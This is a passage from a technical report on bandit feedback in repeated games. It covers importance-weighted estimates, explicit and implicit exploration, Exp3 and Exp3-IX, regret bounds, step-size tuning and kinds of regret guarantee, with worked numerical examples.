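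"Semi-bandit" usually describes problems in which an action has several parts, such as the roads that make up a route, and the player sees the loss on each part it chose but not on the others. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. If every action has only one part, this is bandit feedback, so a reader who brings the usual meaning to the paper by Heliou and colleagues will assume that the players know much less than they do.

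"Full information" is ambiguous too. In research on a single learner facing an arbitrary sequence of losses, no mixed strategies generate the losses, and the phrase means only that the learner sees the loss of every action. In a game, that corresponds to pure payoffs. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, uses it for payoffs evaluated at the other players' strategies, as this report does. The safest way to tell which meaning applies is to check whether the algorithm updates the scores using the others' strategies or their drawn actions.

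### The importance-weighted estimate

A player with bandit feedback has one number and needs $K$. The standard solution is to divide the observed payoff by the probability of the action played and to enter zero for every other action:

$$\hat v_{ia} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\alpha_i = a]}{x_{ia}}\, u_i(\alpha).$$

Lecture notes from UMass mention "inverse propensity scores" as another name. Dividing by the probability of choosing an action compensates for how rarely the player observes it. If a player chooses an action one time in ten, each observation has to count for ten rounds.

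To prove that the estimate is unbiased, hold the others' actions fixed. With probability $x_{ia}$ the player draws $a$ and the estimate is $u_i(a;\alpha_{-i})/x_{ia}$. Otherwise it is zero. The mean is

$$x_{ia}\cdot\frac{u_i(a;\alpha_{-i})}{x_{ia}} + (1-x_{ia})\cdot 0 = u_i(a;\alpha_{-i}),$$

which is the pure payoff. Averaging over the others' draws then gives $v_{ia}(x)$, as before. The argument needs $x_{ia}>0$, which the logit map guarantees.

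The proof also needs the others' draws to be independent of player $i$'s draw in the same round. Farina states this as a condition on the environment, which may react to everything the player did in earlier rounds but must fix the current payoffs before the player draws. Simultaneous moves satisfy this condition. If the second friend saw where the first was heading before deciding, the proof would fail, because the payoff of the café the first friend didn't visit would depend on a reaction that never took place.

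With this estimate, a player can run exponential weights as before. Auer and colleagues' Exp3 algorithm combines exponential weights, the importance-weighted estimate and a little uniform exploration.

### How the variance grows

Take an action that the player chooses with probability 0.1 and that pays 0.6, with the others' actions fixed. The estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 the other nine times. Its mean is 0.6 and its mean square is $0.1\times 36 = 3.6$, so the variance is $3.6 - 0.36 = 3.24$. A player who sees the payoff directly has a variance of zero. In general, an action with probability $x_{ia}$ and payoff $u$ has

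$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat v_{ia}) = \frac{u^2}{x_{ia}} - u^2 = u^2\Big(\frac{1}{x_{ia}}-1\Big).$$

For a payoff of 0.6, this gives:

| Probability of the action | Estimate when played | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.24 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 35.64 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 359.64 |

In a game, the others' random draws add to this variance.

Large payoff estimates can shift a strategy sharply toward an inferior action. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and a player draws an action that has probability 0.01 and earns 0.6. The action's estimated payoff is 0.6/0.01 = 60, so its score rises by 6. This multiplies its odds by about 400 and raises its probability from 1% to 80%, even if another action pays 0.9 in every round. With pure payoffs and the same step size, no probability can change by more than 0.025 in a round.

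The noise harms the player's payoffs less than the table suggests, because it is largest for actions the player rarely chooses. If each action's mean square, $u^2/x_{ia}$, is weighted by the action's probability, the probabilities cancel and the sum is at most $K$, however uneven the strategy is. Expected regret can therefore be bounded without any exploration. A single run can still have large swings, which matter for high-probability guarantees and for the strategies themselves.

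### Mixing in uniform exploration

One way to limit the variance is to keep every probability away from zero. The player computes the logit strategy as usual, then spreads a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability evenly over all actions:

$$\hat x_{ia} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Lambda_{ia}(Y_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The player draws an action $a$ from $\hat x_i$ and divides the observed payoff by $\hat x_{ia}$. A common programming error is to draw from the mixture $\hat x_i$ but divide by the logit probability $\Lambda_{ia}(Y_i)$. This multiplies the mean of the estimate by $\hat x_{ia}/\Lambda_{ia}(Y_i)$, which is large for the actions the player would rarely choose without exploration.

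Every probability is now at least $\varepsilon/K$, so no estimate exceeds $K/\varepsilon$. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an action with a logit probability of 0.001 has an actual probability of 0.0109. If its payoff is 0.6, the estimate when the player draws it is 55 instead of 600, and the estimate's variance falls from 360 to 33.

Auer and colleagues give a different reason for the mixing. An action may give low rewards at first and high rewards later. A player whose probabilities depend only on past estimates might stop choosing it and never find out that it has improved.

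Exploration lowers a player's payoff because the player sometimes chooses actions it has good reason to think are bad. Suppose both friends have settled on café A and use $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each goes to A with probability 0.95, and their expected payoff is 0.904 instead of 1. This loss continues for as long as they explore. Neu (2015) says in *Explore no more* that algorithms with high-probability guarantees typically draw from the uniform distribution on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ times, and that this can hurt performance badly when many actions are poor. A player can shrink $\varepsilon$ over time, but the variance then grows again, so the schedule has to balance the lost payoff against the variance.

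The other players' exploration also introduces a bias, because player $i$ estimates payoffs against their mixtures $\hat x_{-i}$ and not against their logit strategies $x_{-i}$. Player $i$'s own exploration causes no bias, because the estimate divides by the probability the player actually used. If the second friend's logit strategy chooses A with probability 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second friend goes to A with probability 0.86. The first friend's estimates then average $(0.86, 0.084)$, while the payoff vector at the logit strategies is $(0.9, 0.06)$.

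With payoffs in $[0,1]$, the bias in any entry is at most $(N-1)\varepsilon$, because exploration moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each other player's probability. The actual bias can be much smaller. In a congestion game that Lotidis and colleagues simulate, 100 drivers choose between a road with a fixed delay of 1.1 and a road whose delay equals the share of drivers on it. If the logit strategies put all drivers on the second road and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, exploration lowers the expected delay there from 1 to 0.995, a change of 0.005, while the general bound is 0.99.

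### Implicit exploration

The other way to limit the variance leaves the strategy alone and changes the estimate. Kocák and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2014, describe it as only pretending to explore. The player draws from the unmixed logit strategy and adds a constant $\kappa > 0$ to the denominator. The method works with losses, $\ell = 1-u$, instead of payoffs:

$$\tilde\ell_{ia} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\alpha_i=a]}{x_{ia}+\kappa}\,\big(1-u_i(\alpha)\big).$$

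The score of the action played then falls by $\gamma\tilde\ell_{ia}$, and the other scores stay the same.

The switch to losses matters even without the added constant. When a player sees every payoff, subtracting 1 from all of them changes nothing. With importance weighting, the player sees only one payoff, so the shift lowers only that action's estimate, by $1/x_{ia}$. If an action has probability 0.1 and pays 0.6, its score rises by $6\gamma$ when the player works with payoffs and falls by $4\gamma$ when the player works with losses. The expected differences between scores are the same in both versions, but in a single round the payoff version makes the action just played more likely and the loss version makes it less likely.

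Adding $\kappa = 0.05$ to the denominator reduces the variance but biases the estimate. For the same action, with a loss of 0.4, the estimate when the player draws it falls from 4 to 2.67, and the variance falls from 1.44 to 0.64, but the mean estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.4. In general, the constant multiplies the mean by $x_{ia}/(x_{ia}+\kappa)$. At a probability of 0.001, the mean estimate is only 0.008, while the variance drops from 160 to 0.06. No estimate can exceed $1/\kappa$.

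The bias always makes losses look smaller than they are, most of all for rarely played actions, so these actions keep higher scores on average than unbiased estimates would give them. Adding $\kappa$ to the denominator of a payoff estimate would instead make rarely played actions look worse than they are, and the player would neglect them even more.

The player's own expected loss, $\sum_a x_{ia}\ell_a$, suffers much less. Replacing each $\ell_a$ by the mean of its estimate lowers this sum by

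$$\kappa\sum_a \frac{x_{ia}\,\ell_a}{x_{ia}+\kappa} \;\le\; \kappa K.$$

Implicit exploration also makes it unlikely that the estimates greatly overstate an action's total loss. Neu proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no action's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than $\log(K/\delta)/(2\kappa)$, however many rounds there are. With ten actions, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, this bound is about 69.

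The proof is short. Let $\hat\ell$ be the plain importance-weighted loss estimate. Since losses are at most 1, an elementary inequality gives

$$\tilde\ell \le \frac{1}{2\kappa}\log\big(1+2\kappa\hat\ell\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,e^{2\kappa\tilde\ell} \le 1+2\kappa\ell \le e^{2\kappa\ell}.$$

Multiplying over rounds shows that $e^{2\kappa S}$ has mean at most 1, where $S$ is the total estimated loss minus the total true loss. By Markov's inequality, $S$ exceeds $s$ with probability at most $e^{-2\kappa s}$. Choosing $s$ so that this bound equals $\delta/K$ and summing over the $K$ actions completes the proof.

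Auer and colleagues earlier obtained a similar one-sided guarantee for payoffs. Their algorithm Exp3.P adds a bonus proportional to $1/\hat x_{ia}$ to the estimate of every action, including those the player didn't draw, so rarely played actions again look better than they are. Exp3.P still needs explicit uniform exploration, which implicit exploration makes unnecessary. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes both kinds of exploration as ways of accepting some bias to reduce variance. It locates the bias of explicit exploration in the distribution from which the player draws, and that of implicit exploration in the loss estimates.

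Kocák and colleagues developed their estimator for players who see somewhat more than their own payoff. In their example, a website shows each user a news feed, and two of the feeds have the same content, so showing either one reveals how the user responds to both. The estimator divides by the probability of seeing an action's loss rather than the probability of playing the action. If a site shows three feeds with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last two share their content, the probability of seeing the response to each of those two is 0.5. When every action reveals the losses of all the others, the probability of seeing each loss is 1, and without the constant $\kappa$ the estimate is the loss itself.

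### Bias and noise under each kind of feedback

Giannou and colleagues tabulate how far each signal can be from $v_i(x)$, where $x$ is the profile of logit strategies before mixing. A signal's bias is its average error, and its noise is the random error around that average.

| Feedback | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0 | 0 |
| Pure payoffs | 0 | bounded by a constant |
| Bandit, with exploration factor $\varepsilon$ | of order $\varepsilon$ | of order $1/\varepsilon$ |

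The last row shows the bias-variance trade-off, since halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bias but doubles the largest possible noise. Heliou and colleagues call the same estimator unbiased because they treat the exploration as part of the strategy $x$ and so measure bias relative to the players' actual behaviour. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other.

The order $1/\varepsilon$ can refer to two different quantities. In the table, it is the size of the noise, which can reach $K/\varepsilon$. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou and colleagues find that the mean square of the signal is also of order $1/\varepsilon$. An estimate of size $K/\varepsilon$ has square $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ but occurs only with probability $\varepsilon/K$, so it contributes $K/\varepsilon$ to the mean square. The typical error, measured by the standard deviation, therefore grows only like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.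 Convergence proofs may need to control either quantity, which affects how quickly they allow $\varepsilon$ to shrink.

### One round with bandit feedback

Each player runs the following steps at the same time as the others. Scores start at zero, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

```
Given: scores Y[1..K], step size γ, exploration factor ε

1.  m ← largest entry of Y
2.  for each action a:   w[a] ← exp(Y[a] − m)
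3.  W ← sum of all w[a]
4.  for each action a:   x[a] ← (1 − ε) · w[a] / W + ε / K
5.  draw one action b with probabilities x[1..K]
6.  play b and observe the payoff u
7.  Y[b] ← Y[b] + γ · u / x[b]
```

Subtracting the largest score in lines 1 and 2 prevents overflow. Line 7 changes only one score because the estimate for every other action is zero. Implicit exploration uses $\varepsilon = 0$ and replaces line 7 with `Y[b] ← Y[b] − γ · (1 − u) / (x[b] + κ)`.

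With pure payoffs, $\varepsilon$ is also 0, and line 7 adds $\gamma$ times each action's observed payoff to that action's score. The player doesn't need to explore, because it sees the payoffs of actions it didn't choose.

The original Exp3 uses one parameter to set both the exploration factor and the step size. Auer and colleagues write the exploration factor $\varepsilon$ as $\gamma$, and their step size is $\varepsilon/K$. Since no estimate exceeds $K/\varepsilon$, a score can rise by at most 1 per round, so no weight grows by more than a factor of $e$. This bound can fail if the step size is set separately and exceeds $\varepsilon/K$.

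### When players also see each other's actions

In a fourth case, players learn which actions the others took. When Auer and colleagues apply their results to games, they first assume that each player knows all the payoff functions and sees everyone's action after every round. They then consider an "unknown game", in which a player sees only its own payoffs and doesn't know its own payoff function or even how many other players there are.

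A player who knows its own payoff function and sees $\alpha_{-i}$ can calculate $u_i(a;\alpha_{-i})$ for every action $a$, so it has pure-payoff feedback. It still doesn't have full information, because it can infer little about the others' mixed strategies from one observed action each, and past frequencies are unreliable estimates when those strategies change from round to round.

A player who sees the others' actions but doesn't know its own payoff table starts with bandit feedback and can improve on it. If payoffs depend only on the joint action, each round reveals one cell of that table. In the coordination game, a friend who has seen all four combinations of cafés knows the whole table and can use pure payoffs from then on. With ten players and five actions each, the table has almost ten million cells, so importance weighting is more practical.

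## Choosing the step size and exploration against any opponents

A player choosing a step size usually doesn't know how the others will behave, so the standard advice comes from guarantees that hold for every sequence of payoffs. We consider a single player and drop its index. In round $t$, the player draws an action $\alpha(t)$, choosing each action $a$ with probability $x_a(t)$. Action $a$ would earn a payoff $v_a(t)$ between 0 and 1. The payoffs may come from other learners, from a fixed rule, or from an opponent who wants the player to do badly.

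### The bound when the player sees every payoff

The proof follows the sum of the weights, $W(t) = \sum_a e^{Y_a(t)}$, which is the denominator of the logit map. Scores start at zero, so $W(1) = K$. Adding $\gamma v_a(t)$ to each score multiplies the sum by

$$\frac{W(t+1)}{W(t)} = \sum_a x_a(t)\, e^{\gamma v_a(t)}.$$

The right-hand side is the mean of $e^{\gamma Z}$ for a random variable $Z$ that equals $v_a(t)$ with probability $x_a(t)$. Hoeffding's lemma limits the logarithm of such a mean to $\gamma$ times the mean of $Z$, plus $\gamma^2/8$. The 8 arises because the second derivative of $\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{\gamma Z}$ in $\gamma$ is the variance of a variable between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1/4, and integrating 1/4 twice gives $\gamma^2/8$. Adding up the rounds,

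$$\ln W(T+1) - \ln K \;\le\; \gamma \sum_t\sum_a x_a(t)v_a(t) + \frac{\gamma^2 T}{8}.$$

The sum $W(T+1)$ is also at least as large as any one of its terms, so $\ln W(T+1) \ge \gamma\sum_t v_b(t)$ for every action $b$. Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by $\gamma$ gives

$$\sum_t v_b(t) - \sum_t\sum_a x_a(t)v_a(t) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma T}{8}.$$

When $b$ is the best action, the left-hand side is the regret in expected payoffs. The first term on the right comes from starting with an even mixture, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. The second comes from reacting to every round, including misleading ones. The two terms are equal at $\gamma = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, where the bound takes its smallest value, $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$. Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) leaves this version of the bound as an exercise. Its main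 text uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma and gets a bound twice as large.

With $K=10$ actions and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, the best step is 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or about 0.011 per round. With 1,000 actions, the bound rises only to 186. The step doesn't have to be exact. A step $c$ times too large or too small multiplies the bound by $(c+1/c)/2$, which is 1.25 for a factor of two and about 5 for a factor of ten.

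If payoffs span a range of length $R$ instead of 1, the second term becomes $\gamma R^2T/8$. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the bound in this form. The best step is then $R$ times smaller, so in matching pennies, where $R = 2$, it is half as large.

The argument does not depend on how the payoffs are chosen, so the inequality holds in every run, even if an opponent knows $x(t)$ before choosing the payoffs of round $t$.

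### Pure payoffs add only a sampling term

Under pure-payoff feedback, $v_a(t)$ is the payoff against the actions the others drew, and the inequality applies to these payoffs unchanged. It uses the player's average payoff $\sum_a x_a(t)v_a(t)$, whereas the player earns $v_{\alpha(t)}(t)$. Given the past, the difference between the two has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, the sum of these differences over $T$ rounds exceeds $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs* (2022) uses the same step to handle the player's own draws in a bandit proof.

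In the running example with $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 152, so the regret is below 259 with probability at least 99%. The expected regret is at most 107 because the sampling differences average to zero. To measure regret against the others' mixed strategies instead of their draws, we apply the inequality again, once for each of the $K$ actions, which adds at most $\sqrt{2T\ln(K/\delta)}$, here 372. All these terms grow like $\sqrt T$, so the regret per round still goes to zero at the same rate as with full information.

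### The bound under bandit feedback

A player with bandit feedback can run the same algorithm on importance-weighted estimates. The proof is simplest with losses $\ell_a(t) = 1 - v_a(t)$ and the estimate $\hat\ell_a(t)$, which is $\ell_a(t)/x_a(t)$ for the action drawn and zero for the others. Each score then falls by $\gamma\hat\ell_a(t)$, and the sum of the weights is multiplied by $\sum_a x_a(t) e^{-\gamma\hat\ell_a(t)}$.

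Hoeffding's lemma is no help here, because an estimate can be as large as $1/x_a$ and the lemma's extra term grows with the square of the range. The inequality $e^{-z}\le 1 - z + z^2/2$, which holds for $z\ge 0$, works instead. Together with $1+z\le e^z$ it gives

$$\ln \sum_a x_a e^{-\gamma\hat\ell_a} \;\le\; -\gamma\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a^{\,2}.$$

Summing over rounds and comparing with a single action $b$, as before,

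$$\sum_t\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a - \sum_t \hat\ell_b \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_t\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a^{\,2}.$$

Now take expectations. The sum $\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a$ is exactly the loss the player paid, because dividing by the probability and multiplying by it again cancel. The estimate $\hat\ell_b$ averages to the true loss $\ell_b$. The last sum becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_a x_a\hat\ell_a^{\,2} = \sum_a x_a\cdot x_a\Big(\frac{\ell_a}{x_a}\Big)^2 = \sum_a \ell_a^2 \;\le\; K.$$

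The factor $K$ enters at this line. If the player saw all the losses, the sum would be $\sum_a x_a\ell_a^2$, a weighted average that cannot exceed 1. With bandit feedback, importance weighting cancels the weights $x_a$ and leaves $K$ unweighted terms. Seldin's book calls this step "the bandit magic".

The regret is therefore at most $\ln K/\gamma + \gamma KT/2$. The step size $\gamma = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ minimizes this bound, giving $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.0068 and the bound is 679, compared with 107 under full information. The bandit bound is larger by a factor of $2\sqrt K\approx 6.3$, where the $\sqrt K$ comes from the missing observations and the 2 from the cruder exponential inequality. Reducing the bound to 0.01 per round takes about 11,500 rounds with full information and 460,000 with bandit feedback.

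### How much exploration the bound requires

The proof uses no uniform exploration, but it relies on losses. If the scores add up payoff estimates instead, the exponents are positive and the inequality for $e^{-z}$ no longer applies. We can replace it with $e^z\le 1+z+z^2$, which holds for $z\le 1$, so $\gamma$ times the largest possible estimate must not exceed 1. Since estimates can reach $K/\varepsilon$, the player needs $\varepsilon\ge\gamma K$. This much exploration can lower the player's expected payoff by up to $\varepsilon$ per round.

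The original Exp3 of Auer and colleagues works with payoffs and sets $\varepsilon = \gamma K$. In the running example, the best choice is $\varepsilon = 0.037$, which gives a regret bound of about 1,260, nearly twice that of the loss version. Seldin's intuition for the extra exploration is that a player who adds up payoffs can get stuck playing a mediocre action, whereas with losses each draw counts against the action drawn.

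A fixed exploration factor of 0.1 can cost 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, more than the whole bound of the loss version.

Some published schedules explore far more than necessary because of how their regret bounds were proved. In *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) first analyses exponential weights with explicit exploration by bounding the largest squared estimate, which gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$. He then bounds the weighted average of the squares instead and gets order $\sqrt T$ with no explicit exploration. *Learning in Finite Games and Bandits, Cont'd*, the lecture slides of Giannou, Lianeas and colleagues (2021), makes a similar comparison. Exploring at rate $\varepsilon$ limits the variance to order $1/\varepsilon$ for every regulariser. With step size $\gamma$, the regret then has terms of order $1/\gamma$, $\gamma T/\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon T$, which balance at $T^{2/3}$, the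 rate of the 1995 version of Exp3. A finer analysis reaches $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, but the slides give it only for exponential weights.

### Lower bounds, and removing the logarithm

When the player sees all payoffs, no algorithm can guarantee much better results than exponential weights. Suppose a fair coin flip decides every payoff. Any player then earns $T/2$ on average, but the luckiest of the $K$ actions earns more. Seldin quotes a theorem that the expected lead of the luckiest action, divided by $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$, approaches 1 as $K$ and $T$ grow. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree in this limit, including the constant. At $K=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, the expected lead is about 77, still below the upper bound of 107.

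With bandit feedback, it is hard even to find the best action. In a simple example, every action pays off with probability one half except one, which is slightly better. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, an action gets 1,000 draws on average. The average payoff from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.016, so the player cannot reliably detect an advantage of that size. A player who never plays the better action then has an expected regret of about 160. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use this idea to prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least $\sqrt{TK}/20$. The constant is small (the bound is only 16 in the example), but the dependence on $T$ and $K$ is right. Apart from constants, the Exp3 bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

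Other regularisers can remove the logarithmic factor from the regret bound. Orabona uses the Tsallis entropy with $q=1/2$, for which an action's probability falls as the inverse square of its score deficit rather than exponentially, so low-scoring actions keep more probability. In the proof, the second-moment sum drops from $K$ to $\sqrt K$, while the starting-point term rises from $\ln K$ to $2\sqrt K$. Their product is therefore of order $K$ instead of $K\ln K$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{TK}$.

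With the best step size, Orabona's bound is $2\sqrt{2TK}$, which is smaller than Exp3's only when $\ln K$ exceeds 4, that is, with 55 or more actions. In the running example it is 894, compared with 679 for Exp3. Zimmert shows in his thesis that Tsallis entropy is also optimal up to a constant factor both for arbitrary payoffs and for payoffs drawn independently from fixed distributions, even when the player knows neither which case applies nor how long play will last.

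The best possible regret again includes a logarithm if it is measured against more than the player's own fixed actions. According to *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025), the best possible regret against the best of $N$ advisers, each recommending actions in every round, is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$.

### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best constant step depends on $T$. A player who tunes it for 10,000 rounds and then plays a million has a regret bound of about 5,400, compared with 1,070 if the step had been tuned for a million rounds. With the step fixed, the bound keeps growing linearly in $T$.

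A player who doesn't know $T$ can run the algorithm in periods of one, two, four, eight and so on rounds, restarting each time with the best step size for that period's length. The regret bounds of the periods form a geometric series, and their total is at most 3.4 times the bound for known $T$. This doubling trick works with any algorithm that has a regret bound, but it discards all scores at each restart.

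Shrinking the step gradually gives a smaller regret bound than doubling. With all payoffs visible and $\gamma_t = 2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every $T$, about 1.4 times the bound for known $T$. In the running example, the bounds are 107 for a known horizon, 152 for the shrinking step and 366 for doubling. Under bandit feedback, Exp3 with $\gamma_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ has a regret of at most $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, which is 960 in the same example.

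These guarantees apply to the version that rescales the whole sum of past payoffs by the current step. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof shows why rescaling does no harm. For cumulative estimated losses $L_a$, define

$$\Phi(\gamma) = \frac1\gamma\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_a e^{-\gamma L_a}\Big).$$

The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to the step size is the relative entropy between the current strategy and the even mixture, divided by $\gamma^2$, which is never negative. Lowering the step therefore never increases $\Phi$, and each reduction adds a zero or negative term to the regret bound.

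A step-size schedule with low regret can still be slow to eliminate bad actions. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, study games in which some actions become clearly bad only after other players have dropped some of their own. They prove that a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights can take exponentially many rounds to drop all such actions if the step size never increases. An action that did well against the others' early mistakes builds up a large score, which takes a long time to offset. Their variant of Exp3 gradually discounts old payoffs and needs only polynomially many rounds when all players use it.

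### Three kinds of regret guarantee

The $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ bound contains an expectation, and the order of operations matters. In the proof, the action $b$ is fixed before the expectation. What the proof bounds is therefore the pseudo-regret,

$$\max_b\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t v_b(t) - \sum_t v_{\alpha(t)}(t)\Big],$$

while the expected regret has the maximum inside:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b \sum_t v_b(t) - \sum_t v_{\alpha(t)}(t)\Big].$$

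The expected regret is never smaller than the pseudo-regret. The strongest of the usual guarantees is a high-probability bound, under which the regret of a single run stays below some number with probability at least $1-\delta$.

An oblivious opponent fixes the payoffs in advance, so the best action is the same in every run and the pseudo-regret equals the expected regret. The two can differ greatly when the opponent reacts to the player's past draws. For example, consider a game with two actions that both pay 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, the action the player did not draw in round 1 pays 1 and the other pays 0. A player who mixes evenly in every round earns about $T/2$. Each fixed action also earns about $T/2$ on average over runs, since each is equally likely to be the good one, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But in every run one of the actions earns $T-1$, so the expected regret is about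 $T/2$.

Players in a repeated game are such opponents, because they all adjust to each other's draws. A coarse correlated equilibrium is defined by how much a player could gain by committing to one action, measured on the record of one run. In the example, the player could gain half a point per round by committing, so its play is far from any such equilibrium even though its pseudo-regret is zero. Farina therefore warns that pseudo-regret guarantees aren't enough to conclude convergence to equilibria. *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) makes the same point for zero-sum games, where adding the two players' pseudo-regret bounds does not limit the expected exploitability gap.

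The problem arises only under bandit feedback. When the player sees all payoffs, the regret inequality holds in every run, so it also bounds expected regret against opponents who react to the player. When the adversary reacts only to a limited extent, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) bounds the difference between expected regret and pseudo-regret by a term of order $\sqrt T$ plus one that measures how strongly the adversary reacts.

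All three quantities hold the recorded payoffs fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) studies a more demanding measure, policy regret, which compares the player's total payoff with what it would have received if it had played one action throughout and the opponent had reacted to that. No algorithm can keep policy regret small against every opponent. For example, an opponent can give a payoff of 1 forever if the player's first draw was A and 0 forever if it was B, so a player who starts with B can never recover.

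### High-probability bounds with Exp3-IX

A single unlucky draw can cause plain Exp3 to incur large regret. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 rounds, the player draws an action that has probability 0.0001 and observes a loss of 0.4. The action's estimated loss rises by 0.4/0.0001 = 4,000. The other actions lose 0.4 per round on average, so their estimated losses take about 10,000 rounds to rise by the same amount. If the action becomes the best one in the meantime, the player will rarely draw it and so is unlikely to detect the change. Over $T$ rounds, the variance of Exp3's regret can grow like $T^2$, so its standard deviation can be a constant fraction of $T$.

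Neu's Exp3-IX prevents this with implicit exploration, which divides the observed loss by $x_a+\kappa$ instead of $x_a$. The parameters are

$$\gamma = 2\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{KT}},$$

the same step as Exp3 with a $\kappa$ half as large. Neu proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + \Big(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\Big)\ln\frac2\delta.$$

The proof starts from the same inequality as the proof for Exp3, with the new estimates $\tilde\ell_a$ in place of $\hat\ell_a$. The player's estimated average loss now falls slightly short of the loss it paid, by $\kappa\sum_a\tilde\ell_a$. The second-moment sum is at most $\sum_a\tilde\ell_a$. The regret against any action $b$ is therefore at most

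$$\sum_t\big(\tilde\ell_b - \ell_b\big) + \frac{\ln K}{\gamma} + \Big(\frac\gamma2+\kappa\Big)\sum_t\sum_a\tilde\ell_a.$$

Neu's bound on how much the estimates overstate an action's total loss, applied with $\delta/2$, keeps the first sum below $\ln(2K/\delta)/(2\kappa)$. A similar argument adds $\ln(2/\delta)$ to the bound and replaces the estimates in the last term with true losses, which sum to at most $KT$.

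For ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, these terms add up to about 2,140. Neu's stated theorem doubles the coefficient on $\ln(2/\delta)$ and gives about 2,920. The best earlier bound, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi proved for Exp3.P, is $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$, or 4,280. All of these are several times larger than Exp3's 679, but they apply to individual runs and to opponents who react. Some increase is unavoidable, since Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* that the known high-probability bounds are close to the best possible.

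The parameters of Exp3-IX don't depend on $\delta$, so the guarantee holds for every $\delta$, and integrating over $\delta$ gives a bound on the expected regret. In the example this bound is about 1,610, compared with 2,680 for Exp3.P. If $T$ is unknown, the player can set $\gamma_t = 2\kappa_t = \sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$. The leading term of the bound is then $4\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, which is $\sqrt2$ times the leading term for known $T$.

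### Recognising a bad setting

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the formulas give the following settings. The last column shows how far one action's total payoff, actual or estimated, must exceed another's for the player to choose it ten times as often.

| Signal | Step $\gamma$ | Exploration | Lead for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payoffs visible | 0.043 | none | 54 |
| Bandit, losses (Exp3) | 0.0068 | none | 339 |
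| Bandit, payoffs (original Exp3) | 0.0037 | $\varepsilon = 0.037$ | 629 |
| Bandit, implicit exploration (Exp3-IX) | 0.0068 | $\kappa = 0.0034$ | 339 |

A lead of 54 is about what chance alone produces. If two actions pay off by independent fair coin flips, the difference between their totals after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 71. A good step size therefore makes the player respond strongly only to leads at least about as large as those chance typically produces.

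If the step is too large, one action takes over within a few rounds, long before the actions' total payoffs differ by a meaningful amount. With payoff estimates, no exploration and $\gamma = 1$, a player choosing evenly among ten actions can go from playing the first action drawn 10% of the time to playing it 98% of the time after a single payoff of 0.6. Repeated runs with different random seeds then settle on different actions. In a game with several equilibria, such as the coordination game, that can also happen with a sensible step, so testing the setting on fixed payoffs with a known best action is safer.

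**The step is too small.** The strategy is still close to uniform at the end. With $K=10$ actions and $\gamma=0.0001$, if the best action earns 1 in every round while the others earn 0, its score leads by only 1 after 10,000 rounds, and its probability has risen from 10% to 23%. A quick check is whether $\ln K/\gamma$, about 23,000 here, is well below $T$. If it is not, the regret bound gives no useful guarantee.

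**Rare actions cause jumps.** A plot of the scores shows long flat stretches broken by sudden jumps. It helps to record the largest score change in each round. The original Exp3 limits this change to 1 and Exp3-IX limits it to $\gamma/\kappa = 2$, so no action's odds change by more than a factor of about 7. Plain Exp3 has no limit, and changes well above 2 are a reason to add $\kappa$ or reduce the step size.

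## What average play converges to when everyone has low regret

The regret bounds above hold for one player facing arbitrary payoffs. When every player in a game has such a bound, the bounds together also limit the possible records of play.
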